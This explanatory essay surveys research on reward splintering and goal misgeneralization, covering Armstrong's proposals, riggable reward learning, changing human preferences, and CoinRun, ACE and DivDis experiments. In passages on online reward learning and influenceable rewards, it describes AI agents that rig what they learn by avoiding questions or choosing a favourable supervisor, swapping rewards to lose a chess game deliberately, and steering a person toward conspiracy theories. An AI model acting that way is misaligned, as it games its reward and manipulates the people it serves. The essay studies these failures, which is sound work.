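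Sampling the weights hides this problem. Suppose the AI's beliefs about b follow a bell curve centred on 0.25, with a standard deviation of 1. The furred cube's lowest score averages about −0.8 in a sample of ten rules and about −1.8 in a sample of a hundred, so the AI becomes more cautious just because it has more computing time. Armstrong's restriction to simple rules sets a lower limit of 0, the worst score under the four single-feature rules, but which rules count as simple depends on the AI's vocabulary.

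*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared worst-case choice with a milder method, which subtracts the variance of a square's possible rewards from their average. On a set of 12-by-12 grids, the milder method did best in both reward and certainty. Taking the worst of 10 or 100 samples did less well, as did subtracting 100 times the variance. Even with the best method, the robot kept to very safe routes with much lower rewards while it was still unsure what to value. This loss shrank abruptly only when the robot had almost learned the true reward, and by then a planner with no caution was optimal too.

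Liampas uses the term "blindness to success" for a cautious robot's tendency to ignore its goal and stay where its reward estimate is certain. If the penalty on uncertainty were extremely high, the robot could take a harmful action because its estimate of that action's value is certain.

Inverse Reward Design has also been hard to extend beyond small grids. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Armstrong in 2021 that at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had tried to scale it up, "but it proved challenging to get working". Shah didn't say why, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named one obstacle: the robot has to solve planning problems while it works out what Alice wants. They also warned that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. If the robot knew terrain only by its red, green and blue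 colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would express Alice's wishes. Another researcher, Adam Gleave, replied to Shah that other Bayesian ways of learning a reward also keep a probability for each candidate. An AI could therefore choose by the worst score without using Inverse Reward Design.

### Rewarding what is familiar

Armstrong also considered an AI that tries to keep the world similar to its training data. If everyone in the data was human, such an AI would have a reason not to replace people with cheerful robots. He measured familiarity by log Q(e), the logarithm of the probability that the training model gives to an environment e. This is 0 if e is certain and falls without limit as e becomes less likely. He then combined it with the training reward R:

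(max R − R(e)) · log Q(e)

Here max R is the highest reward in training. In training, the first factor is never negative and the second is never positive, so the best possible score is 0. But the first factor is 0 in any environment whose reward equals max R, so the formula doesn't penalise unfamiliar environments that give the high reward the AI is seeking.

In these examples, R runs from 0 to 1. The last column uses R + α·log Q, an additive version that Armstrong also mentions, with α = 0.1.

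| Environment | R | Q | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very happy humans | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Fairly happy humans | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Very happy robots | 1 | One in a billion | 0 | −1.07 |
| Fairly happy robots | 0.9 | One in a billion | −2.07 | −1.17 |

Under the product, very happy robots tie with very happy humans and beat fairly happy ones. The sum puts both groups of robots last, but only because α is large enough. If α were 0.001, very happy robots would score 0.98, above fairly happy humans at 0.90. But a large α can make the AI choose a miserable scene over a wonderful one because the miserable scene is more common in the training data. With α = 0.1, a miserable scene (R = 0) that makes up half the training data scores −0.07, while a wonderful one (R = 1) with a probability of one in 100,000 scores −0.15.

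Robots that never appeared in training have a probability of 0, which has no finite logarithm. Armstrong suggested grouping similar environments and perhaps putting a lower limit on the logarithm. With such a limit, the product still gives 0 to robots at the highest reward. If the training model has no feature that separates humans from robots, neither formula can penalise the change.

Armstrong thought the product was almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. For example, if time is one of the features, everything after the training period is unfamiliar. The AI would also count it against people if they lacked a feature that everyone in its training data shared. He proposed adding labelled examples of robots and letting chosen features, such as time, vary freely.

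These changes require someone to know which features matter. Armstrong's example is a self-driving taxi that learns from successful trips to the airport. On every trip the passengers survived and the taxi was yellow, and nothing in the data shows that survival matters more than color. If engineers want the AI to drive better than the examples, they have to tell it which of the two features it may change.

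### Which question to ask

To choose between "count red" and "count cubes", an AI has to ask about an object the two rules score differently, such as a blue cube. Asking about a normal rube doesn't help, because both rules give it 1. If these are the only two candidates, one yes-or-no answer is enough. The CoinRun experiments also rely on a one-bit question.

With more features, the number of questions depends on which rules the AI considers. Suppose that several two-valued features always went together in training, as colour, texture, shape and glow did:

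| Features | Questions if one feature matters | Questions if the reward is a weighted sum | Questions if any rule is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 5 | 19 | 1,048,574 |

If only one feature matters, the AI can halve the list of candidates with each question by asking about an object that has half of them. For a weighted sum, the supervisor has to give exact scores, and the AI has to learn all but one of the weights, since they sum to 1. If any rule is possible, an answer about one object gives no information about any other, and each new feature doubles the number of possible objects. So asking is practical only if the AI already has a good idea of which rules are plausible.

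Some questions are not worth interrupting the supervisor to ask. Suppose an AI thinks "count red" and "count cubes" are equally likely, and an interruption is as bad as losing 10 red cubes. Guessing how to label blue cubes loses the AI half a point per cube on average, so it should guess if it expects five of them and ask if it expects a thousand. Armstrong agreed that a rigorous method would estimate the value of each answer and also allow for features the AI might discover later.

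Liampas tested questions as well as caution. For each question, a simulated person chose whichever of a few possible reward functions led to the best behaviour. An earlier method that asked about only one environment came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions, but it never fully identified the reward, because one environment often doesn't show everything that matters. When Liampas asked about sets of five or ten environments, the robot found the exact reward after 10 to 30 answers.

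In another experiment, Liampas introduced new features with each set of environments, and the robot needed about 40 answers. But the robot's reward function included these features from the start, with their values set to zero until they appeared. An AI that discovers a new feature would first have to add it to its reward function. The answers also came from a program that knew the true reward. Liampas acknowledges that a person wouldn't know it and would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights.

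People may also have no settled preference to report. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that an AI could then extend the value as people do, using their preferences for consistency, simplicity or respect for the individual. If these preferences allow several extensions, perhaps because the answer depends on how someone presents the problem, the paper recommends "a conservative mix of them all". The AI would check with people at first and continue alone once they could no longer guide it. It would then have to decide which extensions to include in the mix, which is the same difficulty as setting limits on the weights.

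### When the AI can influence the answer

If people's answers depend on how someone presents the problem, an AI that asks the questions can influence what it learns. Armstrong added a footnote to his suggestion about human feedback, warning of problems in theory and in practice. He had published an analysis of one theoretical problem a few months earlier. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an AI that learns its reward while also trying to maximise it. At the end it has a history h, which contains everything it did and observed. A learning rule turns h into a probability P(R | h) for each reward function R, and the AI's final score is

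Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

summed over all the reward functions. It can therefore raise its score either by doing well under the right reward or by steering h towards a reward that is easier to satisfy.

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever answer comes back. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. Whether the child can manipulate the learning depends on what the parents would say:

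| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | None | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Either parent has a 50% chance of each answer, but if they disagree the choice decides the career | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent | Riggable |

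Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the world, so that the AI's actions can reveal it but not change it. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. Learning is riggable if the AI's choice of policy changes the average reward function it expects to learn. If no policy can change this average, the learning is unriggable. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but the second row of the table shows that the reverse can fail.

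Armstrong and colleagues set the example in a small grid. The agent starts with money one step to the north, a stethoscope one step to the south, its father one step to the west and its mother two steps to the east. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, the learning rule gives each career a probability of one half. Suppose the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks its father, its reward becomes the doctor's, and fetching the stethoscope then gives it a total of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it goes north without asking, its expected reward is ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it never asks. By its parents' standard, it has earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

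A factory AI could avoid questions for the same reason. Suppose it can make ten blue cubes in the time it takes to make one rube. While it gives "count red" and "count cubes" equal weight, the ten cubes are worth 5 points. If it knows that the supervisor will say only colour matters, it scores higher by not asking. An AI that judged each option by its lowest score would not have this reason to avoid asking, because blue cubes would be worth 0 until someone answered. But with two supervisors, it would still gain by asking the one who favours cubes.

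The agent may also ask questions it doesn't need to. When the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the learning rule counts only answers the agent has received. It ends up with 9.5, when it could have got 9.9 by going straight to the money. The detour wastes four turns under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward it might learn.

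Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the learning is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

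Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the AI had behaved in some fixed way. For example, an AI could maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the AI on. It could still put its own note in the envelope, but it wouldn't learn anything from that note about what the person would have written. In the grid, they defined the right reward as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The agent collected the stethoscope or the money directly whenever it already knew her answer. When it didn't know her answer but knew that the parents agreed, it asked the father, who was closer. If the parents might disagree, it asked the mother.

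This works because the designers decided in advance that the mother's answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to work out a great deal beforehand. But an AI needs to ask about newly discovered features because its designers didn't know about them. The designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which could themselves splinter as the AI's model of the world improves.

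## Cases where the value itself comes apart

Most of the factory examples have a right answer. The supervisor cares about colour, so an AI that can't decide between "count red" and "count cubes" can ask. When the value is honour or happiness, perhaps nobody has the answer. Armstrong's evidence for this is mostly history and thought experiments. One clear case is enough to show that the parts of a value can separate, but he chose the cases to make his point, so they can't show how often this happens or what a real AI would do.

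### Honour, gender and happiness

In his main post, Armstrong imagines three programmers. Homer builds an AI out of ancient Greek machinery and tells it to increase people's honour. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, tells a Victorian AI to protect women. A modern programmer tells a superintelligence to increase human happiness. Armstrong thinks honour has already splintered, gender is splintering now, and happiness will probably splinter too.

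People have used "honour" to mean reputation, chastity, revenge, a code of conduct and the right to go first. The mixture varies from place to place, yet Armstrong expects that most people in an honour culture felt the word meant one definite thing. Suppose that every man Homer called honourable had a good name, kept his word and avenged insults, and that nobody else did any of these. Rewarding any one of the three would then match Homer's labels. But a man who keeps his word and forgives an insult would score well under one reward and badly under another.

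In middle-class England before 1870, you could infer from someone's dress that she almost certainly could not vote, could not own property if she was married, and was expected to run the household. By the 1960s people could still roughly sort each other into two groups, but they could infer much less from someone's group. Babbage's AI would eventually meet women who vote and own property. It might protect their new rights, or it might try to get them back into the household, since a Victorian's examples of protected women would mostly be women at home.

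Armstrong asks how Homer and Babbage could best have extended their own concepts. He warns against telling them to use ours instead, because ours will splinter too.

The features that usually accompany happiness haven't separated as much, so we can't look up what happened when they did. A happy person today usually has friends, good health and some freedom. They are also made of carbon, remember yesterday and have a sense of who they are. Armstrong is confident that carbon doesn't matter. He thinks no existing fact settles whether someone with no continuity of experience could be happy, so we will choose whether to call that happiness. The choice has limits, since statues of happy people and stories about them clearly shouldn't count.

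His favourite historical example, the secession of the southern states, is better evidence for choice than honour is. When those states tried to leave the United States, nobody had settled whether the constitution let a president stop them. Abraham Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not prevent it. Months later, Lincoln claimed war powers, which he used to prevent it. These opposite policies show that the text and precedents left room for both, but not that both were equally good.

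### Why a value is harder than a description

It is unclear whether people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, are truly happy when they seem to be, or whether a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever is happy. Armstrong's instinct is to count the people as happy and to use a separate term for the program, such as "simple algorithmic happiness".

How we define "happiness" matters little if we only want to describe the world. A psychologist who prefers a narrow definition can invent another word for the cases it leaves out. The best way to draw categories also depends on the subject. Nationality explains more than eye colour in history, but less in genetics. But if happiness is an AI's goal and the definition leaves some people out, the AI may sacrifice their happiness for anything its goal does include.

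Suppose an AI looks after 100 people, five of whom have amnesia. It can give everyone one unit of happiness, or give the five nothing and the other 95 people 1.01 units each.

| Plan | Amnesia counts | Amnesia doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for everyone | 100 | 95 |
| 1.01 units for 95 people, nothing for five | 95.95 | 95.95 |

Under the narrow definition, the AI ruins five lives to make the others 1% happier. A broad definition may be no safer, because if the printing program counts as happy, a million copies of it might outweigh all 100 people.

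A goal can also become ambiguous when the AI gains the ability to change something that used to be fixed. Armstrong imagines an AI that is both a police officer and a social worker, with the goals of enforcing the law and making people happy. No training case involves both goals, so the labels don't determine what the AI should do when they conflict. The AI might find a feature that covers both, such as its programmers' approval, so learning more can sometimes combine separate goals into one. But if the AI later gains influence over the law itself, it could enforce the law perfectly by having the inconvenient parts repealed.

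### The chief executive's teddy bears

In the cases so far, someone could at least recognise the problem. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong looks for a situation where both the AI's goal and people's judgement fail. An AI running a company has learned from examples of good and bad business decisions to raise the share price, and it does not aim to hack the stock ticker. It makes the company produce semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The AI has planned everything that follows. The public objects, the government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, which are supportive listeners, bring their owners prestige and run their social media accounts very well.

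The share price has gone to zero, but the shareholders may be better off. Armstrong doesn't find this part morally surprising, because we can try to estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare that with the value of the lost shares. One reader pointed out that the share price and the shareholders' interests would also diverge under a more ordinary plan, such as a long-term investment that lowers today's price.

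It is harder to say whether anyone should make the teddies. They resemble pets in some ways and servants in others, and we don't know whether they suffer. Armstrong says he could decide either way, and that a person's verdict may depend on which analogy they think of first. He also tells readers with firm views to adjust the story until they are unsure. The example therefore shows that someone can construct a morally ambiguous plan, but readers' uncertainty about it is not evidence that such plans are common.

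Armstrong is somewhat reassured by how people cope with new situations. They rarely conclude that hacking the stock ticker is the right thing to do, and he thinks their failures are more likely than an AI's to be "actively evil" and less likely to be "lethally indifferent". A reader disputed this contrast, arguing that we call certain acts evil because people have already done them and others have condemned them. On this view, an AI that knew about the condemnation and went ahead anyway would be evil in the same sense.

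An AI could try to avoid such cases, but doing so can involve trade-offs. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong suggests something like avoidance for human rights. These rights have been fairly easy to extend because it is usually clear who is human, and some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where it is less clear. If Neanderthals were still around in large numbers, the idea of human rights would be harder to apply. We could draw the boundary wide or decline to create beings that blur it. As an example of the trade-offs, the cheapest way to run a company might involve hiring someone who will spend their salary on making the teddies. To decide whether hiring someone else is worth the extra cost, the AI needs a view on how bad the teddies are.

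### When the odd exception is right

The reader who imagined a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors was worried about an AI that tracks too few features. If the AI has a feature for being on display, it can consider the rule "count the red objects that are not on display" instead of making an unexplained exception for one rube. Nothing was on display in training, so this rule fits the labels as well as "count red". An AI that prefers simpler rules would still reject it, but it could at least consider the right rule and ask about it.

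However, it can't ask about every new feature. Filan raised the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps reaching new lengths. All the evidence so far fits both "keep the balance high" and "keep it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low". The second rule is absurd, but it has the same form as the sensible rule about the display case, which also makes an exception for something that never happened in training.

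Armstrong replied that a person who wanted the balance to fall would probably have left evidence, such as a plan to cash out on a certain date. Most people would also say they don't want their values to reverse for no reason. The factory manager's exception does come with evidence, namely the glass case and the visitors looking at it. To use this evidence, the AI needs to know why people put things in glass cases, which it can't learn from labelled rubes and bleggs.

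### Rules for improving values

Armstrong relies on the rules people already have for improving their values, rather than on a final moral theory. He told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to reach, so extending values is guaranteed neither to work nor to fail. One of his favourite examples of a successful extension starts from the claim that "all men are created equal". The people who wrote this did not intend votes for women, but he sees a fairly straight line from their claim to women's suffrage.

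The value did develop in a consistent direction, but we are judging that in hindsight. People whose society had taken "men" literally would presumably see the same consistency in their own history. Armstrong partly concedes this when he says that our idea of extending a value "well" is itself a value that has to be extended. He also says that if people threw out legal equality and built something new from the same instincts about fairness, they might not get legal equality back. The example is good evidence that people can extend a value a long way without disaster, but weak evidence that their rules for improvement lead to one particular place.

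### Inferring values from other values

Armstrong's account may make values look messier than they are. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that we can infer many of a person's values from their other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. We can infer this without observing the cousin's behavior, because scorpions threaten health and the cousin almost certainly values health.

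He proposes this formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome, xᵢ, given what the person believes. In his example, Miriam wants a vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected loss falls from 30 to 10, so vaccination is worth 20 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

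Knowing the reason for a value settled the case of the gas tank, and it can also help with honour. Suppose Greeks avenged insults because their enemies would otherwise raid them. If a raid is worth −100 and revenge cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, revenge is worth 40. Once courts and police keep the risk at 10% with or without revenge, it is worth 0, and an AI that knew the reason could drop revenge and keep the rest of honour. Such an AI could also tell that the rube in the display case should stay there, because sorting it would leave the manager with nothing to show visitors.

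The formula doesn't help us work out what people value as an end. Some Greeks may have wanted revenge for its own sake, and then r is not zero however good the police are. We can calculate how amnesia affects a person's friendships and plans, but whether a happy moment matters if nobody will remember it is part of r, which the formula takes as given. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience on how people calculate expected value. That research supports the link from ends to means, but it doesn't show what the ends are in a situation nobody has faced.

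He defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. This works for scorpions, because nearly everyone would judge them the same way however the subject came up. But if a person's judgement of the teddies depends on which analogy comes first, the definition gives more than one answer.

False beliefs cause a further problem, which he leaves open. Someone might want to smoke only because they think it is harmless. An AI could give them what they want, or what they would want if they knew it was harmful. Babbage's AI would face the same choice if Victorians kept women from voting because they believed politics would harm women.

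### Whose values?

Living with a supportive, talkative teddy for a year might change the person judging it. This complicates a suggestion from another reader of *Beyond the human training distribution*, who proposed judging a new situation by living in it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by giving each person a family of reward functions, R_θ. Here θ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs and moods, and the AI's actions can change it.

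In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Before the change, Bob scores being shown them at −100. Afterwards he scores it at +100. What the AI should do depends on which Bob it listens to:

| Whose view counts | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracies, if it has at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracies, even if it has only one step |
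| Bob's at the start | Never shows them if he starts as a sceptic, always shows them if he starts as a believer |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with doing nothing | Does nothing |

The figure of three steps in the top row comes from adding up the scores. The first step scores −100 and every later step scores +100, so the total after H steps is 100(H − 2), which is positive from the third step on.

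We can describe this as reward splintering. If Bob was a sceptic whenever he labelled anything, his state of mind is a feature that never varied in training. Two reward functions then fit every label. One scores things as the sceptical Bob would, the other scores them as the current Bob would, and they give different scores as soon as he changes. Adding θ to the AI's model shows the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. An AI that scores things as the current Bob would has a reason to change him, much as the AI in the parents example had a reason to choose whom to ask.

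Following Bob's original values isn't safe either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose view counts, and find that each either allows influence that people might object to or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and how they change, so more data about people would not remove the problem.

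They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the AI's influence look good. Suppose the AI persuades a Victorian that women should vote. He might score this at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards, just as Bob does. Most of us would approve of the Victorian's change of mind and not of Bob's, so we must be judging them by something besides the scores. Armstrong's rules about improvement are a plausible candidate. Carroll and colleagues say that it might help to let people score changes in their own values, though their model can't do this directly. But Bob's rules may change along with his opinions, since people who become conspiracy theorists often also change their ideas about what makes a source trustworthy.

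They use tiny, invented examples, which prove that each rule can fail but not that it usually does. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Preferences that do not exist

Most people have no preference about how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. Armstrong told AXRP that the question is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out, and that it has several possible answers. This differs from a preference that exists but hasn't been recorded, such as Macron's cousin's preference about scorpions.

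We can look for the difference by asking the same question in several ways. If someone gives the same answer whichever analogy they hear first, they probably had the preference all along. If their answer changes with the analogy, they may have no preference, or they may have one that a bias is hiding. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that separating preference from bias requires assumptions that we can't get from behaviour alone. Bob's case is different because he has a definite preference at every moment, but his preferences at different moments conflict.

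More questions, or better inference from other values, will eventually settle the scorpion case. In the *Mona Lisa* case, somebody has to make up their mind, or the AI has to act without an answer. Armstrong suggests mixing the possible answers and relying on diminishing returns. Suppose one rule scores a plan by the square root of the share of the budget spent on art, and another does the same for medicine. An even split then scores 71% of the maximum under both rules. Armstrong says few people's answers lead to a world without art or a world without people.

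Mixing rules works badly when they are opposites. Once the blockchain reaches the critical length, any gain under one of Filan's rules is an equal loss under the other, and Armstrong accepts that no mixture helps. Amnesia is a milder case. If the AI gives equal weight to the broad and narrow definitions of happiness, one unit for everyone scores 97.5 and sacrificing the five people scores 95.95, so the AI does not sacrifice them. If the sacrifice made the other 95 people 3% happier instead of 1%, it would score 97.85 and the AI would go ahead.

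## Experiments in games and image classification

Honour and happiness are too vague for a controlled experiment, so researchers have used simpler goals that can diverge in the same way. They train a system on cases where two features always agree, then test it on cases where the features differ to see which one it follows.

### The coin at the end of the level

The test closest to Armstrong's proposal uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A program generates as many levels as needed. The player starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, which kill on contact, to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the player gets the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps.

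On these levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" always give the same score, so they have the same refactorings. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end. This happened consistently when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

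The failure is easy to reproduce, and easy to prevent if you know about it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result and adds that an agent learned to find coins anywhere when they were spread over the rightmost fifth of the level in training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, but they needed much more variety in a maze game. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large region around it during training.

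More recent methods search for the useful levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested its theory in grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Methods that choose training levels according to the agent's regret did better, but did not always find the policy that is best according to the theory.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes is very similar to the factory. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between colour and shape by offering it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. We can't tell from the training data whether this was a mistake.

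Another experiment used a game in which an agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good plan. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. When the ratio was reversed, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

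Their most detailed study of the CoinRun agent raises a problem for refactoring itself. The agent had two parts, a "critic" that estimates future reward and an "actor" that chooses moves. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials. The critic had learned something like "be at the wall" and the actor something like "keep moving right". Refactoring has to start from a reward function, and this agent contained two different candidates, neither of which was about the coin.

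### Why the wrong goal is easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it uses simpler features than the intended one, or when it gives more frequent feedback. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research which found that the simplicity bias of neural networks can be so extreme that a network relies on the simplest feature alone, even if more complex features predict the labels equally well or better.

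A standard test joins two pictures into one. In training, a handwritten 0 always appears with a photo of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photo of a truck. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) then paired the digits and vehicles at random and tested whether the network could identify the vehicle. A network trained in the ordinary way did no better than guessing, because it had learned to recognize the digits.

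Armstrong wanted simplicity to exclude only absurd rules, but in these experiments it excludes the sensible rule and leaves only one candidate. The question "Is it a truck?" is short in English, but answering it from pixels takes much more work than recognising a 0.

### ACE and its two candidates

In 2023 Armstrong and Gorman's company, Aligned AI, announced that it had solved CoinRun with an "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", or ACE. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. For comparison, they wrote a program that moves right and sometimes jumps, with no input from the level.

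The ACE agent had the same sort of training, and the system kept images of situations that did and did not earn a reward. The agent then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

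A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. For a second agent, the system could show a person two pictures, each with a high score under one candidate, and the person would provide a single bit of information by picking the one that showed success. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

| Agent | What it had from the new levels | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above the right-moving program |
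|---|---|---|---|
| Right-moving program | Nothing | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent | Images without rewards, and one bit from a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper describes the last result as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent, which is true of the right-hand column. But the standard agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels and the ACE agent in about 28%, so ACE removed a little under a third of the misses. The researchers show a level where the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. This is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, because an agent can pick up many coins by accident while moving right.

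With 50,000 test levels, luck in the choice of levels would move each percentage by only about 0.2 points. But the paper gives no error bars and doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. It also includes no agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so we don't know how close to 100% a good player could get. The ACE agent also had 100,000 steps of practice on the new kind of level. That is tiny compared with 200 million, but Armstrong and colleagues don't report the obvious check of giving the standard agent the same practice, with "go right" as its reward, to see how much the practice contributed.

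The prudent agent is more interesting for Armstrong's proposal because it used no human feedback about the new levels. It could do well because the two goals are compatible. In the original game, touching the coin ends the level, so if the researchers kept that rule, an agent could satisfy both goals by running to the end and then returning for the coin.

Kahn (2023) wrote in a news article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, that ACE needed 50 examples with the coin in different places before it learned the right objective. The paper did use 50 levels, but these were only enough to produce the candidates. Further training took 100,000 steps. Since no level lasts more than 1,000 steps, the agent must have played at least 100 more times. Kahn also wrote that ACE tests which objective best explains the new data, but in the paper a person chooses. The agent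 could not have chosen from images without rewards, because they fit both objectives equally well.

Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the aim was to need none. Kahn's other example, an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, shows why. According to Kahn, the car's training data included pedestrians only on crossings, and the woman was crossing elsewhere. An agent in CoinRun can die repeatedly while it gathers images, but the car needed to respond correctly the first time it encountered a pedestrian outside a crossing.

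The ACE paper calls the algorithm "proprietary" and gives neither its code nor its objective function, so outsiders can't use it to repeat the experiment. A patent was pending in 2023. Langosco and colleagues published their code, so the failure that ACE is supposed to fix is much easier to check than the ACE result.

### Faces with captions

Armstrong told AXRP that Aligned AI had considered CoinRun first but started with image classification because it was easier. Its benchmark, HappyFaces, consists of photos of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled set, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and unsmiling ones always have "SAD". An unlabelled set also includes clashing pictures, such as a smiling face with "SAD" on it. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

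The labels fit both a classifier that detects emotions and one that reads captions, and someone might have wanted either. If the AI finds both, it can ask about one picture where the emotion and the caption conflict, and learn which classifier was intended.

The test pictures contain all four combinations of word and expression in equal numbers. A program that reads only the words would average 75%, because it would get every word right and half of the expressions, so only scores above that mean much. The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures in which the word and expression clash. When Aligned AI announced the benchmark, the best result was 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and the best average over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 90.3%. Low mix rates matter because an AI that had just left its training environment might have seen very few clashing cases.

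Some readers doubted that the benchmark tests extrapolation. One pointed out that a program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and use the labelled ones to recognise two of them. It could then assign the remaining two clusters to "happy" and "sad" in both possible ways, producing both classifiers. The reader didn't expect this crude version to win, but the approach makes HappyFaces look like a problem of grouping pictures the program already has.

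Another reader asked what would stop contestants from cropping out the words and training on the faces alone. The company replied that this would be cheating, because it uses the contestant's own knowledge of the features. The first reader thought a customer buying a safety product would welcome such knowledge. The company then said it intended the benchmark as a toy model of detecting splintering automatically, on top of a system that knowledgeable engineers build and monitor. This goal is more modest than extending human values to new situations, and the benchmark suits it better.

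### Classifiers trained to disagree

ACE's workings are secret, but similar methods are public. Lee and colleagues call theirs DivDis. It uses one neural network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. All the heads learn to fit the labelled data, and at the same time DivDis pushes them apart on unlabelled data from the new environment. It trains the network to minimise

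Σ error(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σ D(fᵢ)

Here error(fᵢ) is how badly head i fits the labelled data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one head's label helps predict the other's. D(fᵢ) measures how far the head's mix of labels is from an expected mix, and stops a head from giving every new object the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

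DivDis then picks the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, obtains their labels and keeps the head that labels the most of them correctly. In the digit and vehicle test, one label was enough to find the better head.

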